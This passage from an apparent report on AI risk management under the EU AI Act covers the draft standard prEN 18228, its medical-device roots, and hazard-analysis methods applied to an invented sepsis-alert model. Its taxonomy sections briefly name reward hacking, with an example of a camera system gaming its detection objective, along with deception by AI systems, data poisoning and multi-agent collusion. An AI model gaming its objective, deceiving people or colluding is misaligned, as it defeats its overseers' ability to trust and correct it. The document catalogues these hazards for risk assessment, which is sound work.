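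The standard intended for Article 9 is prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC (the European counterparts of ISO and IEC), wrote the draft and submitted it for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to its scope, the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

The draft takes its definitions of hazard, hazardous situation and risk from Guide 51 and places a "risk scenario" between the hazard and the hazardous situation. In the sepsis case, the chain could look like this:

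- **Hazard:** the model can ignore values whose codes it does not recognise.
- **Risk scenario:** the laboratory changes its codes, the model loses part of the patient's record, and no alarm sounds.
- **Hazardous situation:** a patient is developing sepsis on a ward where staff rely on the alarm.
- **Harm:** the patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment starts too late.

Writing out the chain of events is more useful than recording "missed sepsis" as a single risk, because the vendor can then look for a way to interrupt it at each step. A check on incoming codes addresses the hazard, advance notice from the laboratory addresses the scenario, and a nurse's round can still prevent the harm if both fail.

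JTC 21 changed Guide 51's definition of harm. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry with a longer sample of the draft, gives the new definition as injury or damage to people's health, or "interference" with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of those. But the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property or the environment in its own right, so a provider could face a kind of incident that its risk file didn't have to cover.

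Interference is also broader than harm in the everyday sense. Reading a patient's record without consent interferes with the patient's privacy even if the patient never finds out and loses nothing. Providers following the draft still have to think in terms of probability and severity, which is harder when there may be no damage to measure. The draft's definitions distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions.

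The order of work follows Article 9 closely, with the criteria first:

| Step in prEN 18228 | Related part of Article 9 | What the sepsis vendor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability criteria (4.4) | Paragraph 5 | Decide how much risk of missed cases it could justify, and on what evidence |
| Risk analysis (6) | Paragraph 2(a) and (b) | Describe intended use and misuse, write out the chains from hazard to harm, estimate the risks |
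| Risk evaluation (7) | Paragraph 2(b) | Compare the estimates with the criteria |
| Testing (8) | Paragraphs 6 to 8 | Run the model on records with altered codes |
| Risk control (9) | Paragraphs 2(d) and 5 | Build in the code check, then verify that it works |
| Overall residual risk (10) | Paragraph 5 | Consider missed alarms, false alarms and unequal performance together |
| Review (11) | Paragraph 2 | Review the risk management work as a whole |
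| Pre-market and post-market activities (12) | Paragraph 2(c) | Collect reports and alarm data from hospitals and act on them |

In prEN 18228, risk analysis includes identifying hazards, as it does in Guide 51 but not in ISO 31000. Testing comes before risk control, which fits the first purpose Article 9 gives for testing, choosing the risk management measures. The provider must also verify the measures afterwards.

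prEN 18228 requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A committee could hardly have chosen one level for sepsis alarms, exam marking and border control, but this leaves the most contested decision to the company that wants to sell the product. The draft restricts the choice somewhat by tying acceptable risk to the current values of society, as Guide 51 does, so the vendor could not defend a high rate of missed cases by pointing to its development budget. A provider that follows the draft's steps in order still has to work out how to arrive at a level.

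### The medical-device standard behind it

Much of prEN 18228 resembles ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO 14971 covers analysis, evaluation, control, overall residual risk, review and post-production activities, in that order. JTC 21 kept the sequence and inserted a clause on testing. It took the definition of "risk management file", the collected records of the process, directly from the European edition of ISO 14971, and several other definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for writers of medical-device standards. The statement that providers must set criteria but that the standard sets no levels is also nearly the same as in ISO 14971.

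This was a sensible model to choose because medical-device makers have long had to justify products that can injure some patients while helping others, and notified bodies know how to examine their files. The sepsis vendor probably has an ISO 14971 file and could add AI hazards and risks to fundamental rights to it.

If a residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer weigh it against the device's medical benefits. Neither Article 9 nor the list of clauses in prEN 18228 has a separate step for this. The question of benefits is unavoidable for a sepsis model, because a model that misses some cases may still catch many that staff would have missed. A provider could consider benefits when it sets its risk criteria, but it would have to do so openly and at the start.

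ISO 14971 was also developed around devices whose design stays the same between versions. Borrowing its structure does not provide a failure rate for a model whose input data may soon change.

### Why ISO/IEC 23894 could not serve

JTC 21 began work on its own risk management standard even though ISO/IEC 23894 already existed and using it would have saved years. The committee declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

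The texts suggest a fuller explanation. ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements, so an assessor has nothing to check. It also keeps ISO 31000's definition of risk, so an organisation can share a risk or retain it under its own criteria. Under Article 9, however, the provider must reduce the risk to other people until the remaining risk is acceptable. Adding a European preface to ISO/IEC 23894 would not have fixed this, because the whole document relies on its definition of risk.

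ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and CEN and CENELEC put it forward for adoption in Europe, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that it is not intended to be harmonised under the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will therefore not give a company a presumption of conformity.

### Status of the draft

JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comment. The European enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment, ran until the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited comments on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November. Neither DIN's entry nor the iTeh catalogue gives the result of the European vote. As of June 2026, iTeh listed 30 March 2027 as the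 planned publication date.

A favourable vote at enquiry could get the standard published sooner but leave it weaker. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote that normally follows. The committee leaves the comments for the next edition, so providers could be working with a first edition that the committee already knows has faults.

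An unfavourable vote would not necessarily mean a long delay. The sister standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but was published by July, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal, which made it the first harmonised standard for the Act. If prEN 18228 appears on 30 March 2027 and the Commission takes about as long to cite it as it took for EN 18286, providers of Annex III systems will have roughly five months to use it before their duties begin. That is little time for a company starting from nothing, so it makes sense to start from the draft and check for changes later.

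### AI in safety functions

For some products, the provider must first decide whether AI can do the job. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a learning system to stop a press when a worker's hand comes too close. Stopping the press is a safety function, and engineers build such functions to functional-safety standards, chiefly IEC 61508. These standards call for a specification, traceable development and evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough.

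ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by whether it can meet those expectations:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the necessary evidence.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify methods that would close the gap.

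A short decision tree that an engineer can read in full might qualify for Class I, but a large neural network is unlikely to, because nobody can trace its parameters back to written requirements. The report also classifies how a product uses AI, because a network that controls the press directly needs stronger evidence than one that engineers use only during development. If the evidence is too weak, the manufacturer can add a conventional safeguard, such as a light barrier that stops the press whatever the camera system has detected.

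TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, can contain them because it is a set of technical specifications. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the series as under development in July 2026.

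## Drawing the boundary and finding the hazards

Under any framework, a provider can reduce only the hazards it has found. To find them, it first has to decide what the system is for and how much of its surroundings to examine.

From here on, the sepsis example uses one set of invented figures. The model runs in a hospital group with 100,000 admissions a year, of which 4,000 involve sepsis. It catches 3,200 of those cases (80%) and misses 800. It also raises 9,600 false alerts. Staff therefore receive 12,800 alerts a year, about 35 a day across the group, and one in four is correct.

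### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The vendor might state that the software's intended purpose is to read the records of adult patients on general wards and alert the ward nurse when a patient may be developing sepsis. The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. Staff keep up their regular checks on every patient, whether or not there is an alert.

This is more useful than "detects sepsis early" because it names the patients, the person who receives the alert and what that person does next. The team can then go through it phrase by phrase and ask how people might depart from it:

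- Nurses take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, and check less often. This is a form of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Managers judge nurses by how fast they respond to alerts, so nurses click "seen" before they have seen the patient.
- The hospital connects the alerts to its ordering software, which then orders antibiotics without waiting for a doctor.

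According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The vendor could start by asking a few nurses what shortcuts they would take on a busy night.

### Which parts and people to include

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a real model of this kind, which a Dutch hospital was developing to predict sepsis in preterm infants. In their guideline, the choice of boundary depends on which parts the designers have some control over, how much the analysts know about those parts, and what law or policy requires. They drew three boundaries for the Dutch model, around data collection, model development and clinical use, and analysed each in turn.

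In the invented case, the components include the model, the software that translates laboratory codes, the patient record system and the screen that shows the alerts. Other companies supply some of these. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list such dependencies, or to record who is responsible where suppliers' products meet, and that this leaves blind spots. The change of laboratory codes falls into one of them, because the laboratory has no reason to think about the model and the vendor has no reason to track when the laboratory changes its codes.

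The boundary should include some people who never use the software. If a nurse leaves one patient to check a false alert on another, the first patient is affected too.

A vendor will be tempted to draw the boundary around the model alone, because that is the part it can test. The 9,600 false alerts are then only a figure in a test report. If the boundary includes the nurses, the assessment also counts the time they spend on those alerts, which at ten minutes each is 1,600 hours a year. Nurses may also start to ignore alerts. Suppose they dismiss one in ten without looking, whether it is right or wrong. Then 320 patients whom the model caught get no benefit from it, and staff act on an alert in only 2,880 of the 4,000 cases, or 72%, although the model's test result is still 80%.

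It is easy to leave out people who would be involved in using a system. Rismani and colleagues included the doctor in their diagrams of clinical use but left out the nurse and the parents "for simplicity of the analysis", though they noted that both would probably be involved.

### HAZOP and the missing specification

Once the boundary is set, the team can search for hazards. Engineers in the chemical industry developed one of the best-known methods, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team divides the system into sections and writes down what should happen in each, which is called the design intent. It then combines a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than", with the things that can vary in each section, such as flow or pressure. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, and the team records its causes, consequences and any existing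 safeguards.

For the sepsis model, one section is the link from the laboratory. Its design intent is to deliver every result to the model promptly, with the right value and matched to the right patient.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No readable result arrives | The laboratory has changed its codes | No alert for some patients who need one |
| More | The same result arrives twice | The network resends it after a fault | The model treats one bad value as a trend and raises a false alert |
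| Less | Only some of the blood values arrive | The laboratory sends results in batches | The model works from an incomplete record |
| Late | The result arrives hours after the sample | The laboratory has few staff at night | The alert comes too late to speed up treatment |
| Other than | Another patient's result arrives | Someone has mislabelled a sample | A false alert for one patient and none for the other |

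HAZOP works well here because everyone agrees on what the link should do. The first of the five assumptions behind the older methods is that there is a specification like this to deviate from.

The assumption fails when the team reaches the model itself, because neither a strict nor a loose statement of the design intent helps the team find hazards. If the intent is "alert for every patient who is developing sepsis, and for nobody else", the model deviates from it 10,400 times a year while working as its developers expected. If the intent is "catch at least 80% of cases", no single missed case is a deviation, even if the patient dies.

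A partial remedy is to write the intent for groups of patients, for example that the model should catch at least 80% of cases on every ward and in every age group. The team can then apply the guideword "less" to each group. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 cases follow surgery, and the model catches half of those and 90% of the rest. It still catches 3,200 cases, or 80% overall, so the overall figure doesn't show the shortfall among surgical patients. But the team can apply the guideword to surgical patients only if it thinks to consider them as a group.

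The difficulty is greater for systems that take open-ended instructions. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots, points out that automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a user's request can create behaviour that isn't on the list. The sepsis model has only one function, so its vendor can at least describe the task.

### FMEA and the parts of a network

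Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, the analysts list the ways it can fail, the effect and cause of each failure, and the controls that could prevent or reveal it. They usually then score each failure, which estimates risk rather than finding it.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
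| Code translation | Drops values it does not recognise | The model loses part of the record | The laboratory changes its codes | None |
| Model | Gives a patient with sepsis a low score | No alert | Unclear | The nurse's regular check |
| Alert service | Sends the alert to the wrong ward | Nobody examines the patient | The patient has moved | A second alert if nobody responds |
| Screen | Shows the alert below older ones | The nurse sees it late | The list is in order of arrival | An alarm sound |

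Three of the rows lead directly to something an engineer can fix, but the row for the model does not, because nobody can fill in the cause. The second assumption, that analysts can study a system's parts separately, matters here. A research scientist interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) said that a model's key functions are often spread through it with no boundaries to assess, especially in larger models.

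Analysts can avoid the problem by treating the whole model as one part. The FMEA of a medical workflow in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) lists only three causes of a faulty prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. The first and third point to something people can check, but "unstable model" mostly restates that the prediction was faulty.

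*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models the inside of a neural network layer by layer to look for root causes, and demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency braking system. Engineers can point to each layer in the code, but nobody specified its task in advance, and retraining can change what every layer does at once. Even if the vendor could trace a missed patient to the fourth layer, it could not simply replace that layer with a sound one, as a mechanic would replace a valve.

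How badly the assumption fails depends on the type of model. The Dutch hospital's model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An analyst can read each weight and see whether, for example, heart rate counts for too much.

FMEA can also cover more than machinery. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that includes changes to an interface's format, unclear rules for escalating problems, and automation bias. Using that list, the vendor would probably find the laboratory codes.

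An analysis of the product's parts could still overlook alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when too many alerts are false. In the sepsis case, this can happen even when the model performs at its 80%, the service delivers every alert and the screen shows them all. An analyst might find the problem by listing the steps in the process, including "nurse responds to alert", which a list of parts would leave out.

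### Structured what-if

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a guided discussion. A facilitator brings a short list of prompts, such as timing or amount, which the group turns into "what if" questions. The group then records the risks, their sources and any existing or proposed controls. It usually considers the system as a whole or in large sections, so SWIFT takes less time than examining every link or part.

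A session on the sepsis model could produce questions like these:

- What if an alert arrives during the handover between shifts?
- What if the laboratory changes its codes?
- What if one nurse gets five alerts in an hour?
- What if the software is down for a night and staff have got used to relying on it?

A laboratory technician would think of the second question at once, and a nurse would think of the third. A group of software engineers might think of neither, and SWIFT has no table where an empty cell would show them what they had missed. The choice of participants therefore matters more in SWIFT than in the other methods. Published lists of AI hazards can fill some of the gaps afterwards.

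### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Its starting point is that many accidents in complex systems happen while every component is working as designed, because the components and people interact in an unsafe way. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
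2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls what, through which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could bring the unsafe action about, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the situation.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Take the action "the model alerts the nurse":

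- **Not given:** a patient is developing sepsis and no alert comes.
- **Given when it should not be:** the patient has no sepsis, and the nurse leaves someone who needs help.
- **Given too early, too late or in the wrong order:** the alert comes after the patient has collapsed.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the alert disappears at the end of a shift before anyone has acted on it.

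The next action down is "the nurse calls the doctor". It is unsafe if the nurse does not call when a patient has sepsis. In one scenario, three out of four alerts have been false, so the nurse expects this one to be false too. The analysts can identify this problem, known as alert fatigue, without assuming that anything has broken. In their study of the preterm infants, Rismani and colleagues identified twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use and also linked excessive alerts to alarm fatigue.

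They also drew the control structure twice, once for when doctors may ignore the system and once for when the hospital requires them to use it. In the first, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is only feedback. In the second, the system is above the doctor. The software is identical in both cases, but a false alarm is harder for the doctor to resist in the second.

Feedback can also affect training. Suppose the vendor plans to retrain the model on the hospital group's own records. Some patients who trigger an alert get antibiotics early and recover before anyone confirms sepsis, so their records show the warning signs but no sepsis. A model trained on those records learns that the signs are harmless. In principle, this could affect the records of up to 3,200 patients a year, all of them cases the model got right. A control structure that includes retraining has an arrow from the patient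 records back to the vendor, which gives analysts a reason to ask how treatment has changed the data. In HAZOP or FMEA, they would ask only if someone had listed the training data as a section or part to analyze.

Rismani and colleagues found a related hazard in the Dutch data. Some features might be in an infant's record only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that relies on them could do well in tests on old records but fail in practice, where it is meant to give a warning before anyone suspects sepsis.

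STPA gives no likelihoods, so it produces a long list of unsafe actions without ranking them by importance. It represents people as controllers who give commands and receive feedback, which is a rather poor description of a nurse and a doctor working out a diagnosis together. It is also slow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and notes that it is mainly used in fields such as aviation. For AI companies with no structured method, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for this in a few weeks.

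The sepsis vendor can use more than one method. The easiest way to start is a SWIFT session with nurses and laboratory staff. HAZOP suits the data links, FMEA suits the software around the model, and STPA is worth the effort for the alerts and the retraining.

### Trials on machine-learning systems

The evidence that these methods work on AI is encouraging but limited. In their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, from six companies, whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked participants how they would apply the methods to systems they knew.

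Participants liked the structure of both methods. They thought FMEA gave little help with the way people and models interact, and that STPA handled this better but would require more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, and nobody carried out an analysis. The same paper describes an earlier, less hopeful study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

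In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the same product, a system that generates images from text. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight industry experts but did the analyses themselves, taking 10 to 12 hours for each method at each of three stages. When they analysed how training data was prepared, they identified 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. When they analysed how the model was integrated into a product, they identified 14 and 16.

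The two methods differed more in the kinds of problem they found than in the number. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Both analyses found plausible problems with little detailed information about the model, so the methods could also help a hospital that buys a model it cannot inspect.

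None of these studies checked its list of hazards against what later went wrong. They show that people can use the methods on AI systems and find things worth fixing, but not what share of all the hazards people find this way.

### Language models as assistants

Much of the work is the tedium of going through every combination, so language models are an obvious aid. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of an industrial plant and had them write complete HAZOP worksheets. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. So a worksheet can look right when most of its scenarios are invalid, and a busy reviewer may not notice.

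Other tests had mixed results. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA on their own, neither analysed the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

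GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026. Better tools also help. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every control action and each of the four ways it can be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to govern its analyses, while a weaker pair recovered 12. Stronger models evidently do better at this kind of work. But the entries cover only the controllers and actions that the model has already listed, so they would not reveal that a nurse was missing from the control structure.

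Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI draft spends most of the available time checking what is there and too little looking for what is missing. This is his main worry, and it would remain even with a much better model. He estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but this figure does not come from measurements. He cites some support from other work, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

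In one of the arrangements he describes, people do their own analysis first and then use the model to look for gaps, which avoids much of this problem with little extra effort. At the hospital group, the nurses and laboratory staff would hold their SWIFT session before using a chatbot. The model might then add hazards that other hospitals have reported, but its output is unlikely to reflect this laboratory's plan to change its codes in March unless someone in the session has mentioned it.

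## Which AI hazards the frameworks name, and which they leave out

A team can use published lists to find hazards that none of its members has encountered. The lists range from seven entries to more than 1,700, and most include bias, privacy breaches and attacks on the system. They differ much more on hazards that appear only after release or only in systems that act on their own.

### The lists for organisations

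Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 lists eleven objectives that an AI risk can affect: safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and explainability, accountability, ease of maintenance, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and enough good data for training and testing. Annex B lists seven risk sources: machine learning itself, the level of automation, a complex environment, a system that people cannot see into or explain, hardware faults, problems during the system's life cycle, and immature technology. The standard costs money, but Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), an identical national edition, shows the exact headings in its free table of contents.

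A team can read both lists in two minutes, but the headings are very broad. For example, "Risk sources related to machine learning" covers most of what could go wrong inside the sepsis model, so it doesn't help the team decide where to look.

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) covers much the same sources in more detail. Steimers and Schneider compared their list with drafts from an ISO/IEC working group, which helps explain the resemblance. They discuss two kinds of distribution shift under the complexity of the task and its environment. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the new laboratory codes or a factory's switch to a different sensor model. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. It would occur if doctors began treating infections earlier, so that the same blood values no longer indicated the same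 danger.

They also describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its developers wanted. In their example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people keeps its sensors on the people it has already found and misses events elsewhere. Someone working only from the heading "complexity of environment" would be unlikely to think of this hazard.

Steimers and Schneider then checked their list against recent fatal accidents. Some of the accidents involved weak hardware, which was missing from the list despite a long review of the research, so they added it. Few makers of such lists describe checking them this way.

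NIST's list is in the generative AI profile by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. It contains twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that the system presents with confidence.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content.**
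4. **Data privacy:** leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it.
5. **Environmental impacts:** mainly the energy that large models use.
6. **Harmful bias and homogenisation:** worse results for some groups, for example because of unrepresentative training data, and outputs that become too alike.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** automation bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment.
8. **Information integrity:** disinformation and misinformation on a large scale.
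9. **Information security:** help for hackers, and attacks on the model itself, including data poisoning (tampering with training data to change what a model does).
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content.**
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data or software from other suppliers that nobody has checked properly.

The profile's list of twelve risks omits distribution shift. That is defensible because distribution shift affects older kinds of AI just as much, and NIST's main framework covers monitoring in use. The sepsis model isn't generative, so its vendor could skip most of the twelve risks. That would change if the vendor added a feature that summarizes each patient's record, because a summary can include an allergy the patient doesn't have. If the political revision of the NIST framework extends to the profile,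 information integrity is the entry most likely to be affected.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The longest list is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) drew its risks only from existing lists. They started their search for these lists with more than 17,000 articles. The March 2026 edition of their paper counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) gave the same figures in October 2026, in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*.

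MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* groups 1,725 risk entries into 24 subdomains within seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The last domain includes systems that pursue goals of their own, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, and multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact and may collude, come into conflict or set off a chain of failures.

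A separate classification records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether it is intentional, and when it arises. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that in the first version, from 2024, 65% of the risks arose after deployment and 10% during development. These are shares of entries in other people's lists, so they don't measure how often anything goes wrong. But they suggest that a vendor who looks for hazards only in the training data and test results will miss most of the risks on those lists.

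Only 7% of the frameworks in the repository mention multi-agent risks, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

The repository's total of 1,725 entries overstates the number of distinct risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that the repository lists equivalent risks from different frameworks separately. The repository also has separate entries for causes, mechanisms and harms. For example, it lists "lack of diversity in development teams", which can lead to "dataset bias", which can lead to "discriminatory outcomes". Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of the entries to a subdomain in their own scheme and left out the rest, which lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

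### Risk sources in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains no list of hazards, but *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) extracts one from its requirements for high-risk systems.

They first split the legal text into single obligations, using words such as "shall" to mark where each one starts. This gave 111 candidates. They removed 24 that imposed no separate duty on providers or deployers, such as permissions and instructions to the Commission, which left 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

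Four raters with a background in AI engineering or research then sorted the 87 requirements into three groups: those that directly address a risk source specific to AI, those to run a process, and those to produce documents. The raters practised on 21 requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. Each rater then classified all 87 and recorded their confidence, which determined how much each vote counted.

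Only 27 requirements (31%) directly address an AI-specific risk source. Another 40 concern processes and 20 concern documents.

| Article | Requirements | Directly address an AI-specific risk source |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data | 19 | 11 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12: record-keeping | 8 | 0 |
| 13: information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 |
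| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 87 | 27 |

Although the count for Article 9 is zero, the article still requires providers to find all known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and leaves them to work out what those are. Schnitzer and colleagues think the legislators left this open on purpose. They stress that the risk sources in the other articles are a minimum, and that a provider's full duty may go well beyond them.

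The raters wrote a short label for each risk source they saw in the text, and two researchers merged the labels into a list of 40 risk sources. Seventeen concern data, such as inaccurate labels and unrepresentative samples. Thirteen concern people, including automation bias and the lack of a way to stop the system. The other ten are technical, such as data poisoning and self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops.

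The raters agreed only modestly, as measured by kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.69 for the classification as a whole but 0.61 for deciding whether a requirement addresses an AI-specific risk source, the question the 31% depends on. One pair of raters reached only 0.46 on that question. All four raters worked at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows consistency but doesn't prove the answers correct. Lawyers might well arrive at a different percentage. The zero for Article 9 looks more reliable than the 31%, because any reader can see that the article's wording is general.

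According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the requirements that directly address AI-specific risk sources do not explicitly mention distribution shift, emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody designed or expected) or explainability. The claim about explainability is debatable, since their own list includes output that lacks interpretability. The omission of distribution shift matters more for the sepsis vendor. The entries on incomplete and erroneous data come from Article 10, which deals with data for training, validation and testing, but the laboratory changes its codes when the model is already in use. The nearest entry is "lack of robustness", from Article 15, and a vendor would have to interpret it broadly to apply it to laboratory codes.

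### Twelve hazards compared

The table below compares four of these sources on twelve hazards. "Named" means that a heading, short description or legal requirement refers to the hazard itself. "Implied" means that the hazard falls under something broader, such as the general duty in Article 9. For ISO/IEC 23894, the table uses only the annex headings, though the text beneath them is more specific. Some classifications are matters of judgement.

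| Hazard | ISO/IEC 23894 annex headings | NIST's twelve generative AI risks | EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | MIT's 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Implied (data quality) | Named (harmful bias) | Named (Article 10) | Named (unequal performance) |
| Distribution shift | Implied (machine learning) | Absent | Implied (Articles 9 and 15) | Implied (lack of robustness) |
| Feedback loops | Implied (machine learning) | Implied (homogenisation) | Named (Article 15) | Implied (lack of robustness) |
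| Automation bias | Implied (level of automation) | Named (human-AI configuration) | Named (Article 14) | Named (overreliance) |
| Data poisoning | Implied (security) | Named (information security) | Named (Article 15) | Implied (security attacks) |
| Confabulation | Implied (robustness) | Named | Implied (accuracy, Article 15) | Named (false information) |
| Weapons misuse | Implied (safety) | Named (CBRN) | Implied (Article 9) | Named |
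| Unexpected capabilities | Implied (machine learning) | Absent | Implied (Article 9) | Named (dangerous capabilities) |
| Gaming of the training objective | Implied (machine learning) | Absent | Implied (Article 9) | Named (reward hacking) |
| Deception by the system | Implied (transparency) | Absent | Implied (Article 9) | Named |
| Interactions among agents | Implied (complexity of environment) | Absent | Implied (Article 9) | Named (multi-agent risks) |
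| Economic harm | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |

Distribution shift, the hazard that stops the sepsis alarm from sounding, is the only one of the twelve missing from every column. Some of the 1,725 entries behind MIT's subdomains may well mention it, and Steimers and Schneider discuss it at length, but a team working from the summary lists would have to think of it on its own.

The lower half of the EU column depends almost entirely on Article 9, which gives providers a duty but little help in meeting it. A regulator could reasonably expect a company to have considered deception, for instance, but a company that had never heard of the problem would not learn of it from Articles 9 to 15. Several of these hazards matter most for general-purpose models, which have separate rules in the Act and are the main subject of AI companies' own safety frameworks.

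Three columns omit economic harm, for different reasons. The AI Act's high-risk requirements protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so losing a job counts only if it also affects a right. NIST's main framework includes harm to society, but none of NIST's twelve generative AI risks concerns employment or the distribution of wealth. This gap is minor for the sepsis vendor but would be large for a company whose product replaces call-centre staff.

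The frameworks' poor coverage of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, seems to be mostly due to timing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their own taxonomy with 18 other frameworks. For risks from agents, they found only weak matches in the AI Act and NIST's main framework, and none in ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's generative AI profile. Nearly all the close matches were in frameworks from 2025 or later, most of them written specifically for agents. Standards and laws take years to negotiate, but companies began to deploy agents widely within about eighteen months.

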